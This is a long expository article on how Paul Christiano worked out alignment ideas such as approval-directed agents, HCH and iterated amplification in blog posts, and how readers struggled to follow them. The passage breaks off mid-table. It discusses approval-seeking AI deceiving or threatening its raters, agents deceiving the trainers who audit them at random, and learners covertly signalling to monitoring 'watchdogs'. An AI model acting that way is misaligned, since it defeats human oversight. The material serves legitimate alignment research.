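# Paul Christiano's use of informal blog posts to develop AI alignment research

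## Christiano's blogs and why he wrote there

Paul Christiano is an American theoretical computer scientist who works on AI alignment, by which he means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. From about 2014, when he was still a graduate student, he worked out much of his thinking on the problem in public blog posts, most of them on Medium. The posts are informal and often tentative, and some introduced ideas that other researchers later used. People have praised the practice as open and fast, but have also complained that the posts were hard to follow and that academics in machine learning had trouble using them.

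In 2017 Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from data. He then went to OpenAI where, according to Filan (2021), he came to run the language model alignment team. The OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In 2021 he left and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. He later worked for the US government, by his own account as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at its replacement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director while still advising the government part-time. That September he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and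 security committee.

### Papers, preprints and forums

In most sciences, researchers publish findings through peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper and a journal or conference accepts or rejects it. This can take many months, so machine learning researchers usually also release a preprint, a version made public without waiting for review, most often on the server arXiv. A preprint still has an abstract, a discussion of earlier work, a list of references and normally a definite result, such as a theorem or an experiment, while a blog post can omit all of these.

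Alignment research developed partly outside this system. Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009 for essays on rationality and where AI has always been a major topic. In October 2018 the LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum, a public discussion site for alignment research, and some of Christiano's older posts reappeared there that year as a sequence, a set of posts in reading order. Readers on both sites vote on posts and debate them in the comments, so assessment comes after publication.

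Christiano did not think this situation was especially healthy. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that alignment was still nowhere close to a normal field of academic inquiry (Wiblin and Harris, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, 2019). Its researchers disagreed more than people in a mature field do, and they had no common method that everyone expected to make progress. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that academics may codify their methods until they stop seeing other options, and that a more freewheeling style could be an advantage. Christiano called the question interesting but didn't take up this defence. He thought it was bad that alignment researchers couldn't simply pick up an existing set of tools, and a little bad that they had no mature tools of their own yet. The exchange doesn't support presenting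 his blogging as a stand against academic method.

### The Medium blog

Before moving to Medium, Christiano wrote up some of his early work on AI safety on a site called Ordinary Ideas and cross-posted from it to LessWrong. The move seems to have started with a 2014 post, "Approval-directed agents", which proposes an AI that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest instead of pursuing a goal of its own. He published the post on Medium and put a short notice about it on a discussion forum. (The notice is now on the Alignment Forum, which did not exist at the time.) He called the arrangement an experiment. Medium lets readers comment on particular sentences, so he wanted remarks on the writing and on small points to go there, and he suggested keeping the big-picture discussion on the forum.

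At least one reader did this. On the forum, the reader called the proposal really interesting and promising, but added that most of their inline comments on Medium were more critical and did not reflect their overall view. The arrangement worked, but it split the feedback, so someone who read only one site would have seen either the objections on Medium or the praise on the forum.

The experiment turned into a blog. On *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index page on the explanation site Arbital, Christiano described the contents as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems." Above the list of posts, he acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on large-scale risks from technology, much as academics do at the foot of a paper. Christiano called the subject "AI control" in those years, and the blog later moved to ai-alignment.com.

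The index lists 41 posts, and their titles suggest that he returned to earlier topics. "Approval directed agents" is closely related to "Approval-directed bootstrapping" and the later "Abstract approval-direction". He posed a problem in "The steering problem" and took stock of it in "The state of the steering problem". Four titles deal with imitation, which means training an AI to copy what a person would do, and they suggest differing views. For example, "Against mimicry" is listed directly above "Mimicry and meeting halfway".

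A larger group concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. "Problem: safe AI from episodic RL" and "Challenges for safe AI from RL" are about whether one could build a safe system that way, while "Reward engineering", "Efficient feedback" and "Optimizing with comparisons" are about where the reward would come from. A machine-learning researcher of the time would have recognised these as questions about their own methods, but would probably have been confused by "Indirect decision theory" or "Of simulations and inductive definitions", and could not have guessed the subject of "The absentee billionaire" from its title. The list doesn't show which posts are central and which are digressions.

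"Approval-directed agents" shows what a post looked like. It runs to a few thousand words and opens with a toy case in which an agent, Arthur, estimates how a human, Hugh, would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Christiano then discusses the advantages he sees, reasons to doubt that the idea is coherent, and how one might write the code if some black box did all the hard parts. The post has no experiments or theorems, and it uses links instead of formal references. Throughout, he tells the reader how much weight to put on his claims. He says that he feels less comfortable with one case than with another, and that the details are illustrative at best. Near the end he lists three big concerns about his own proposal and calls them his priorities for follow-up research, which makes the post something like a work plan as well as an argument.

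He also revised posts in place. In a later note in the same post, he wrote that he no longer agreed with the conclusions of one section. He had argued there that some ways of building AI, in which the designer searches blindly for a program that behaves well, probably could not produce an approval-directed agent, but he had since come to think they probably could. He referred readers to the AI Control blog for his ongoing work, which he had not yet written up clearly but hoped to publish "in a clear format by the end of 2016".

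Christiano did not always reach a firm position in his posts. In one on "act-based agents", systems that try to serve a person's short-term preferences, he admits that it is unclear exactly what "narrow" preferences are and where the important differences lie. But he ends the post more optimistic than he began, and names the research problems he thinks most promising. In the comments under a copy on Arbital, he recorded that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a much more pessimistic writer on alignment, objected to this optimism. Readers of the Medium version would not necessarily have known about the objection.

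### Sideways View and later outlets

Christiano kept a second blog, sideways-view.com, for subjects other than alignment. When Wiblin introduced him in the 2019 interview, he told listeners that the alignment research was on ai-alignment.com and that the other blog covered many unrelated subjects. The posts that Wiblin and Harris list for that episode include ones on whether humanity could leave a useful message for a civilisation that evolves after our extinction, whether selling shares in harmful companies does more good than refusing to buy their products, whether carbon dioxide in stuffy rooms makes people think worse, and creatine. The split was sensible, though a reader who wanted all of Christiano's views on the future had to know about both blogs.

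During *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that Christiano held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, someone asked him how many new blogs he expected to create in the next five years. He replied that he had started three in the previous ten years and one in the five before that, so one or two seemed a good guess. He said a lot depended on whether ARC would get its own blog or inherit ai-alignment.com. ARC got its own and was still posting technical updates there in 2026. Christiano also has a Substack newsletter under his own name, so his guess was about right.

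Christiano used Substack to explain his decision to join the OpenAI board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He adds in a footnote that these figures are his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that produces precise estimates. The stakes are much higher than in 2014, but his manner is similar. The older distinction between kinds of writing also remains in his biography on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, which lists his writing about alignment, his blog and his academic publications separately (MATS, *Paul Christiano*).

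### What he said about communicating research

Christiano gave a practical reason for trying Medium, which had to do with comments. The 2021 session shows more of what he thought public writing was for and how much of it a researcher should do. He had just left OpenAI, largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. Readers left him about 80 questions.

One participant asked whether more alignment researchers should hold such sessions. Christiano guessed that researchers should spend something like 5 to 10% of their time on public communication, and perhaps 1% of that on sessions like this one. He listed podcasts, papers and informal blog posts as other ways to communicate. This is an unusual way to think about papers, which universities treat as the product of research and a basis for hiring. He said researchers could spend less time on communication if other people specialised in it,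 and elsewhere in the session he said he hoped eventually to hire people to do this. Their main work would be to clarify ideas, communicate them and deal with the outside world, and he could imagine 25 to 50% as much of that work as frontier research.

He then said that talking one-to-one with other researchers and practitioners is "way more valuable than broadcast communication". He also kept up with other people's work mostly by word of mouth. He sometimes browsed conference proceedings or arXiv but rarely found much there that he valued. The blogs made his thinking available to anyone, but by his own ranking they were less valuable than conversation. Although he didn't say so, it seems to follow that readers who couldn't talk to him were at a disadvantage, because they missed whatever came up in those conversations.

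Christiano also said there was a big gap between what he had written up and what he would like to write up. His favorite of the ideas he hadn't written up, which he called "epistemic competitiveness", was central to his thinking. He also hadn't written up his reasoning about whom an AI should be aligned with, or why he wanted to keep that question separate from the technical methods. He thought the researchers at MIRI had many unwritten ideas too. When a reader asked whether the field should produce more books, he agreed that it would be good to have more arguments pinned down, explained carefully and collected in one place, though books "take a long time to write".

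When asked to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world, Christiano's first suggestion was that he might have crowded out people who would have done better. Newcomers might feel they had to engage with his writing to be taken seriously, and find that annoying. The field might look like a confused mess with sloppy standards, partly because of him. Or he might have claimed ideas early, making it harder for others to get credit for developing them properly. He was answering a hypothetical question, not saying that any of this had happened. But publishing many half-finished ideas increases the last risk, since a loose early version may be enough to establish who had an idea first.

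Christiano said that writing helped him recognize his most important research mistake. Between 2012 and 2014, he dismissed imitation learning and more or less gave up on every approach based on machine learning. He saw the problem only when he sat down to write out more carefully why those approaches were doomed.

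## How iterated amplification was worked out in posts

Christiano saw his dismissal of imitation learning as part of a wider habit. He said in 2021 that he had regretted basically every time he avoided a solution because it felt like cheating. Often the solution really didn't work, he said, but knowing exactly why had been important. The imitation-learning mistake is the best evidence that writing affected his research, because he could name the error, roughly when he made it and what he was doing when he noticed it. But he was recalling it about seven years later, and it concerns the effect of writing an argument out carefully, which he could have done in a private notebook. The posts he began in December 2014 are a good place to look for whether publishing also helped.

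When someone asked Christiano what work he was most proud of, he named two candidates. One was making reinforcement learning from human feedback more practical. The other was the theoretical work in these posts, which led from approval-directed agents to iterated amplification, and then to a clear picture of its limits. Iterated amplification means training ever stronger AI systems by repeating two steps. In amplification, a person tackles harder problems by working with many copies of the current assistant. In distillation, developers train one faster model to do what that group can do. Christiano said some of the steps in the theoretical work were really hard for him at the time, though basically all of them now felt obvious.

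LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, an index of posts on the subject, dates posts by when they reached the forum, even if they were first published earlier, so readers can easily get their order wrong. For example, it lists Yudkowsky's criticism of capability amplification under May 2018 and Christiano's introduction to the idea under January 2019. Several of the republished posts give their original dates at the bottom.

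### Where to find a smart overseer

Christiano published *Approval directed agents* on 1 December 2014. An approval-directed agent relies on its overseer's ratings, so it can decide only as well as the weaker of the two. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if they aren't. This raises the question of why the overseer wouldn't just play the game himself.

Christiano answered that the ratings are mostly hypothetical. The agent predicts what the overseer would say after a few hours of thought, perhaps with powerful computers and many assistants. Even if the agent makes billions of small decisions each second, the imagined overseer can think about each one in depth, and the resulting system can be much smarter than the overseer.

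The overseer's ratings need to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Christiano imagines an agent that sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes the overseer knows for sure whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99. The agent therefore crosses, because a collapse gets the same 0 as a needless detour. One fix is to give a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that will collapse and only a small penalty for needless caution.

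Christiano left three questions open. Could an approval-directed agent be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer? Could programmers define approval through examples alone? Could anyone build an intelligent approval-directed agent that did not pursue goals internally? He was cautiously optimistic about the first two and thought the third was probably the most important.

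Three weeks later, in "Approval-directed bootstrapping", he returned to the first question. He proposed letting the overseer consult the agent while rating its actions. The overseer also rates the agent's advice, and can consult the agent again to do so, and so on. Christiano noted that this defines an infinite regress before the agent has done anything. The system could be trained by occasionally asking the real overseer for a rating and learning from the answer. At first the agent is little help, but as it improves, it helps the overseer judge better, and the agent then learns from those better judgments. The post is only a few paragraphs long, and it doesn't explain why small errors would stay small from one round to the next.

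On 29 January 2016, Christiano named the regress HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with suggesting a recursive acronym. He asked readers to imagine a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. He had described many variants before, but HCH gave him a precise object to reason about, although readers later found that the name had a weaker and a stronger meaning. He considered it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

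Nobody can build the perfect version, so Christiano defined some that people might be able to build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a reinforcement learner looks for the output that such a person would rate highest. Neither can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. Christiano's intuition was that the reinforcement learner could probably match that algorithm and the predictor probably couldn't, but he said he didn't know.

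### Copying people or seeking their approval

These two versions of HCH correspond to training an AI to copy people and training it to seek their approval. A week after naming HCH, Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation, which he had dismissed a few years earlier, was already a dominant way to train machine learning systems. Object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, although few researchers described their work as imitation.

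Imitation appealed to Christiano partly because a system that maximises approval may find unintended ways to get it, such as deceiving or threatening the person who gives the ratings. A system that copies a person would have less reason to look for such methods.

Most realistic systems can't copy a person exactly in any rich domain. Christiano pointed out in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how the system approximates an objective it cannot meet. For example, a robot that can copy a surgeon's first incision but not the rest of the operation should not make the incision. He thought falling back on maximisation was sensible and was the only response researchers really understood, but he still wanted to spend some time trying to "fix" direct imitation.

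One reader later objected that the objective is clear enough, because developers can train the imitator to minimise its KL divergence from the human, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This defines what the system is approximating, but an imitator can do well on that measure and still occasionally do something no human would do.

Meanwhile, Christiano had turned approval-direction into a concrete protocol and said it corresponded to code "we could literally write today." Most of the time the system just acts, but with a small probability it first sends a description of the action to a human operator. The operator scores the action between −1 and 1 with help from other AI systems, including one that can rebut the first system's case.

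An earlier version of the protocol also had "watchdogs", slightly less intelligent programs that filtered what the learners told the operator. Christiano removed them because the smarter learners might implicitly communicate with them, and he remarked that this might be a bad omen of surprises to come. Readers could see both the error and why he fixed it, but he seems to have found it himself.

### Three kinds of amplification

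Christiano then wrote an explicit proposal called ALBA and put code for it on GitHub. By this stage most of the difficulty lay in amplification, which he divided into problems of capability, reliability and security.

"Capability amplification" examines how far repeated amplification can improve a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving. If A⁺ is the amplified version of policy A, then a policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to C. An obstruction is a division of all policies into a lower and a higher group such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never produces one as good as a policy in the higher group. Repeated amplification that starts in the lower group therefore never leaves it.

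A commenter on the forum copy of *capability amplification* had expected a simpler definition and worked out why it would fail. Under that definition, C could be reachable from B, and B from A, without C being reachable from A, in which case there would be no matching idea of an obstruction. The commenter concluded that Christiano had chosen the right definition. A referee might do similar checking, but here it happened after publication and did not change the post.

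Reliability amplification combines agents that are usually right into a group that is right more often. As an illustration, suppose that each copy of an assistant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and that the copies make errors independently. If we ask three copies and take the majority answer:

- all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512
- exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384
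- the majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

With five copies the figure is 94.2%, and with enough copies it gets as close to 100% as we like. Voting cuts errors by a larger factor when they are rare. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, a vote of three is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, though it uses three times the compute.

Christiano considered his scheme much subtler than a majority vote. When he added the scheme to the ALBA code, he moved one issue from a list headed "FIXME: will fail" to one headed "TODO: needs improvement".

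All of this assumes that the copies' errors are independent. If every copy gets the same 20% of questions wrong, a vote among them can be right at most 80% of the time, even with a thousand copies. This is a serious problem for copies of a single model, because they have the same training and will tend to fail on the same inputs.

Security amplification is meant to shrink the set of inputs that make the whole group of copies fail together, such as a strangely compelling argument that would mislead any copy who read it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Alex Zhu posted in July 2018 and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, treats it as an open question how to increase an agent's capabilities without introducing misaligned behaviour.

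### The general scheme

In "Benign model-free RL", from 19 March 2017, Christiano combined the parts of his approach. "Model-free RL" is reinforcement learning without an explicit model of the world to plan with, and "benign" means roughly that a system has no aims contrary to its user's. He admitted that the post overlapped extensively with his ALBA post, but he hoped it would be much clearer, and he now thought the general strategy mattered much more than the particular implementation in ALBA. In *Iterated Amplification*, his overview of the 2018 sequence, Christiano put the post in the section he called the core and described that section's first four posts, including this one, as variants of the same idea.

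The scheme works like this:

1. Start with a trusted human, H.
2. Learn a reward function from H's judgements and use it to train an agent, A. It is less capable than H but runs much faster.
3. Amplify A. For example, give H an hour to think about each problem and let H consult A thousands of times in that hour. The combination is slow and expensive, but it should make better decisions than A does.
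4. Distil the combination by using its judgements to train a new agent, A⁺, which runs as fast as A but is more capable.
5. Let H work with A⁺ instead of A, and repeat.

The scheme rests on three hopes: that an overseer smarter than the agent can judge it safely, that training works with only occasional judgements (since the overseer takes so many resources to run), and that a team of aligned agents can be smarter than any one member and still be aligned. If all three hold, the best team so far can always train an aligned successor that is slightly better, and the argument proceeds by induction from the first human.

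Christiano knew that the induction could fail gradually, because the chance of error might grow exponentially over the rounds. For instance, an error rate that starts at 1% and doubles every round reaches 64% after six rounds. He therefore needed reliability amplification as well as capability amplification.

He also estimated how much computation the scheme might add. He assumed that learning the reward and making the agent robust would add 10% to the computation needed for training. He also assumed that the system would call on the overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, and that each call would take as much computation as 1,000 runs. The calls would add another 10%, for a total of 20%, which he said he would be happy with. Training a whole series of agents could take much more computation, unless the early ones need little. If each agent takes a fifth as long to train as the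 next, the earlier agents add only 25% to the training time of the last one.

According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a new agent should be stronger than the old one but much weaker than the old one's amplified group, so the group is in a position to catch the new agent if it tries to deceive the people and agents who train it. Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so the group audits the agent at random and punishes any subversion it finds very harshly in training. If, for example, the group audits 1% of actions and catches every deception it audits, the agent loses on average by deceiving when the penalty is more than 99 times the gain.

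Audits can fail because the auditors need to understand why the agent acted as it did, and Zhu calls producing comprehensible explanations a major open problem. He also warns that people often mistake Christiano's scheme for repeated imitation alone. Imitation gets the new agent started, but most of the assurance that it is aligned comes from rewarding approved behaviour and inspecting the agent's reasoning.

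In March 2017 Christiano thought there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that this basic strategy could eventually produce benign agents as capable as the best model-free ones. His largest technical doubt was whether these agents would be robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general. He had recently made practical implementation his priority because he thought he would now learn more from experience than from working out further conceptual details.

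### What readers' comments changed

In March 2018 Christiano publicly asked for criticism of iterated amplification by announcing a *Prize for probable problems*, which drew 63 comments on LessWrong. He already knew of plenty of possible problems, so he wanted arguments that some problem would defeat every version of the approach. His first example was that amplification might be unable to handle some important parts of cognition.

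Yudkowsky wrote a criticism that month, posted in May with Christiano's replies included, saying he could see no concrete setup in which all the parts worked at once. Christiano's replies often dealt with an objection locally but, in Yudkowsky's view, made some other difficulty worse. This seems like a natural risk of developing a scheme in separate posts, each about one missing part. Christiano could fairly answer that he was describing a research programme and had not claimed a finished solution, but that doesn't show that the parts fit together.

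Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often commented on Christiano's posts, had a clearer effect, at least on other readers. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, from April 2018, William Saunders wrote that recent posts and the discussions around them had changed his view of what the approach claimed to accomplish and what role the overseer played in it. He found Wei Dai's comments particularly useful, and worried that people who hadn't read the right posts and comments might miss the change. The comments led to Saunders's post, but it's harder to establish that they changed a later post by Christiano.

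Christiano and Ought, a research nonprofit, made an important change when they moved from amplification through imitation towards amplification through approval. Much of the record of this change is outside the blog. A commenter who later tried to explain the move relied mainly on an email conversation with Christiano, Saunders and another researcher. As the commenter understood it, imitation runs into problems once the amplified overseer is more capable than the model in training could ever become.

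This looks a lot like the problem in "Against mimicry", with the amplified group in place of the human. That public post had already described the essential difficulty, but someone who relied only on the posts would have had to work out for themselves that it had arisen again.

### The limits he later acknowledged

In 2021 a reader noticed how old the posts in the sequence were and asked whether iterated amplification was still being pursued. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though not yet worked out in detail, and that he now saw two limits on it.

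The first problem is that a trained model may pick up knowledge that people can't reach or check by breaking questions into smaller ones. Christiano explored this in a post called "Inaccessible Information". He had described the resulting dilemma on a podcast while he was still at OpenAI. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that people can't follow. They can approve the design without understanding it, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that the AI could do.

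The second limit is on the size of the tree of questions. In a December 2020 post, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes had described a parallel problem for debate, a related method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The problem was obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that even a capable opponent can't locate. Christiano still thought the tree could be arbitrarily large compared with what the overseer could manage alone, but it now seemed that the models' capability limited its size.

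These problems led to imitative generalisation, which Barnes presented on the forum in January 2021. Christiano saw it as closely continuous with iterated amplification. It rested on very similar assumptions, and HCH limited it in basically the same way. It didn't handle every case either, so he and his colleagues were turning to the hardest cases for methods of this kind. He acknowledged that other researchers might accept a method that fails only in situations that may never arise, but he wasn't comfortable relying on that in his own work.

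The public drafts recorded doubts early. Christiano said he had discussed some of the issues before 2018, and in the HCH post he had already wondered whether the predictor version could match its underlying algorithm. He couldn't tell then whether the problems would force a fundamental change or only minor adjustments. Barnes's post came almost five years after the HCH post. Publishing probably helped expose these errors sooner, because it let people such as Saunders, Yudkowsky and Barnes work on the scheme while it was unfinished. But Christiano seems to have caught the errors with the clearest histories, imitation learning and the watchdogs, himself.

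## Why readers found the posts hard to follow, and the guides they wrote

Some readers needed weeks to understand Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, well enough to criticise it. Part of the difficulty was unavoidable because his ideas were new and unfinished. But he also changed what some of his terms meant, and readers who had learned an old meaning could easily miss the change.

### Terms that changed

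HCH, which has a weak and a strong version, is the clearest case. In the weak version, each person in the imagined tree receives a question, can pass smaller questions down to copies of themselves, and sends an answer back up, with no other communication. In the strong version, they can also talk to each other directly and share a memory that everyone can read and write. Christiano had written a separate post called "Strong HCH", but by July 2018 he meant the strong version whenever he mentioned HCH. Most other people still took it to mean the weak one, as Zhu warned in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*.

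The difference affects what HCH can do. Zhu considered how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket. In the weak version, someone who works out a piece of calculus can report it only to the person who asked, so the group has trouble building up knowledge. In the strong version, they can write it into the shared memory for others to use. Zhu thought the rocket would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, though he was still somewhat confused about the details. So a reader with the weak version in mind could make a sound objection that didn't apply to what Christiano meant.

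The name of the subject also changed, from "AI control" to "AI alignment". This has become more confusing because "AI control" now usually means research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned, while Christiano's early posts under that name are mostly about building systems that try to help.

Zhu calls "alignment" an imprecise term, and it wasn't quite the property that Christiano wanted to preserve from one round of amplification to the next. If a helpful assistant delegates to another, and so on for a hundred layers, the last one may have a badly distorted idea of what the user wants. Christiano therefore wanted each system to be extremely cautious about whether it was really helping, and to check with its overseer when unsure. He usually called this "corrigibility".

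### The guides

Critics had to decide which posts to treat as the proposal. When Stuart Armstrong wrote *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* in March 2018, he based his understanding mainly on one post. He condensed the scheme into the formula A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the human and A[n] is the assistant after n rounds. The formula describes the loop but leaves out the audits and other checks that were meant to keep each new assistant aligned.

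Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already published a short explanation on Christiano's blog. A link to it appeared on LessWrong on 5 March 2018, and Zhu later recommended it as an introduction. It didn't clear up everything, and on 20 April, three days after Saunders posted his own clarification, a user called Vaniver published "My confusions with Paul's Agenda".

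Zhu posted the FAQ on 1 July. He had been very confused, had talked to others with similar confusions, and had asked Christiano for clarification many times. Earlier drafts still contained serious errors, which Christiano asked him to correct. These errors are probably the best evidence that the posts were hard to understand, because Zhu made them even though he was keen on the ideas and could question their author.

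Because Christiano endorsed the final version of Zhu's guide, critics could argue with it without worrying that they were attacking Zhu's mistakes. The guide corrects people who took Christiano's optimism about the research to mean he thought he had solved alignment, a common misunderstanding. He didn't think it was close to complete. Zhu also admits that he was still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of a trained agent's reasoning, and what that implied about the agent's abilities.

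A researcher who later reviewed the FAQ wrote that it was the first thing that made Christiano's agenda clear as a whole and not just in "bits and pieces". The reviewer also called the FAQ a major factor in their decision to work on the agenda.

Christiano himself tried to make the posts easier to follow by arranging them in a sequence on the Alignment Forum, which began with a preface on 10 November 2018. In the preface, he offered the sequence to readers who want "something more structured than ai-alignment.com". It had five sections, and he meant the posts to make sense when read in order, without following the links. After the first section, each post was supposed to address a basic question raised by the earlier ones. He suggested that some readers might prefer to start with the third section and go back if they got lost, and said that some knowledge of machine learning and statistics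 would help.

The forum released the posts in instalments, alternating with other sequences. Near the end, notices under the preceding posts gave 2 February 2019 as the date for "Security amplification" and 8 February for "Meta-execution", but a reader later pointed out that neither was in the sequence's overview. Someone who relied on the overview would have missed the post on security amplification, which was one of the three kinds of amplification that Christiano thought he needed.

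Readers still wanted guides after the sequence came out. In August 2020 Chi Nguyen published one with an estimated reading time of 39 minutes on LessWrong, compared with 19 for Zhu's FAQ and 6 for Cotra's summary. Nguyen had no background in machine learning or AI safety and had spent about four weeks on the guide in the summer of 2019. Nguyen believed that no existing guide was both easy to understand and complete.

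Christiano reviewed part of the text, and Nguyen inserted his comments word for word. Nguyen had reported Christiano's view as being that a corrigible system must also be aligned with its user's intentions. Christiano commented that he didn't really think this was true, though he might well have said it. A careful reader could evidently follow what he wrote and still end up with a view he didn't hold. Rafael Harth published another guide that November.

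### Did Yudkowsky and Christiano understand each other?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (May 2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky warns that he may be attacking a misunderstanding. He says he can't claim to pass an ideological Turing test for Christiano's position, meaning he can't claim to state it well enough to pass for someone who holds it.

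Yudkowsky's main objection is that a system made of aligned parts may not itself be aligned. He imagines a huge bureaucracy of agents who each work for a single day, none of whom understands the work as a whole. One of them might know only arithmetic in the morning and understand algebra by evening. He asks how such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they carried out the steps of a program they didn't understand. In that case, their good intentions would have no effect on the program's goal.

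Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on aligned parts to make an aligned whole. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, then combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can break difficult thinking into small pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

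So they did understand each other on the central point. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, "though not his account of my current beliefs". Two exchanges show what he meant:

- Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person. Christiano agreed that it would be, but thought exact imitation was implausible and wasn't counting on it.
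- Yudkowsky calculated the cost of training a million predictors and comparing them to find the dishonest ones. Christiano answered that this was one of three approaches he had once listed when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem, and that he had since become pessimistic about it.

Yudkowsky had got much of this from talking to Christiano, not from the posts. Christiano thought conversation was a much better way to communicate than writing, but it doesn't seem to have helped much here, because his views had changed since they last spoke.

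Summaries could also mislead readers. In the comments, someone posted a summary by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, which gave Christiano's reply to the main objection as "there is no optimization pressure to be unaligned". Another commenter took this to mean that Christiano had already removed the pressure, and accused him of self-delusion. Christiano answered that removing it was the goal. He offered to edit the offending text and added, "I often write sloppily". But his original reply had been clear, because its list of steps began with "My goal is to", which the summary left out.

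In another thread, a commenter used "corrigible" to explain why an AI would avoid doing things people wouldn't approve of. Another commenter asked if that was what "approval-directed" meant. The first commenter had been thinking of a "benign act-based agent", a third term from Christiano's posts, and edited the comment.

### Were the rough posts worth it?

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, defended the posts in *Three Kinds of Research Documents* (2019). He distinguished exploration, which records new ideas for the first time, from explanation, which makes ideas accessible, and academic writing, which has to satisfy a research community. He considered many of Christiano's posts exploration. He thought they were numerous and novel, but he and several people he had talked to found them confusing, partly because the terminology sometimes changed between posts. Gooen had once seen this as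 something of a weakness, but he came to think it was pragmatic, because Christiano could have written only a fraction as much if he had tried to make everything readable to the average LessWrong user.

This is plausible, but it leaves out the readers' time. Suppose ten more hours spent making a post clear would have saved 100 readers 15 minutes each, or 25 hours in total. The work would have been worthwhile unless an hour of Christiano's time was worth more than two and a half hours of theirs. Nobody recorded the real figures. Nguyen's four weeks alone come to about 160 hours if they were full-time, though Nguyen spent some of that time writing a guide that saved other people time.

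Gooen could reply that it is more efficient to let someone else do the explaining, and he gives Zhu's FAQ as a good example. But Christiano still answered Zhu's questions, corrected the drafts and later commented on Nguyen's guide. He could also have easily prevented some of the confusion by keeping the extra word in "strong HCH" when that was what he meant. Gooen's defence seems right about the unfinished ideas but much weaker about the changing terms.

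Gooen's own post had a similar problem. He originally called the first category "clarification", and a commenter objected that the word normally means making something easier to understand, which was almost the reverse of what Gooen intended. He renamed it "exploration" in August 2020, after rereading the post and finding it confusing himself.

In 2021 Christiano advised new alignment researchers to read basically everything public on the subject, because there wasn't much of it. That was sensible advice, but it meant each newcomer had to deal with the same confusing posts. In the same session, he considered how his research might turn out to have done harm. Among the possibilities he found most plausible was that the field might seem a confused mess with sloppy standards, partly because of him. He next suggested that he might persuade people of things that were false. If he was 80% sure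 of something and convinced others, he said, there was still a 20% chance that he had pushed them in the wrong direction. Hard-to-follow posts probably increase this risk, because readers who can't check an argument may just trust the author.

Still, he thought people usually had more reason to worry that their work wouldn't matter than that it would do harm.

### "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano could also be very precise. In "Takeoff speeds", which he published on sideways-view.com on 24 February 2018, he predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Similarly, output would double over eight years before it doubled over two.

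Output that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, so a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year and a one-year doubling means 100%. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little under 24 years. Even the "slow" part of a slow takeoff, the four-year doubling, would be about six times as fast as recent growth.

Other people could use this definition without asking Christiano what he meant. Daniel Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to economic history for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He concluded that the doubling of world output in the 300 years after 1300 was not technically a precedent for a fast takeoff. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Christiano could also use the definition to give odds, and in 2021 he put the chance of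 a fast takeoff at about 25%.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the full definition when discussing how quickly robots and factories could multiply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also uses the definition, but notes that it could miss rapid progress inside laboratories that haven't yet released their systems.

The trouble was the word "slow". In *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong user drew the growth curve that the definition brought to mind, and a commenter replied with a different picture. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures are roughly:

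| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
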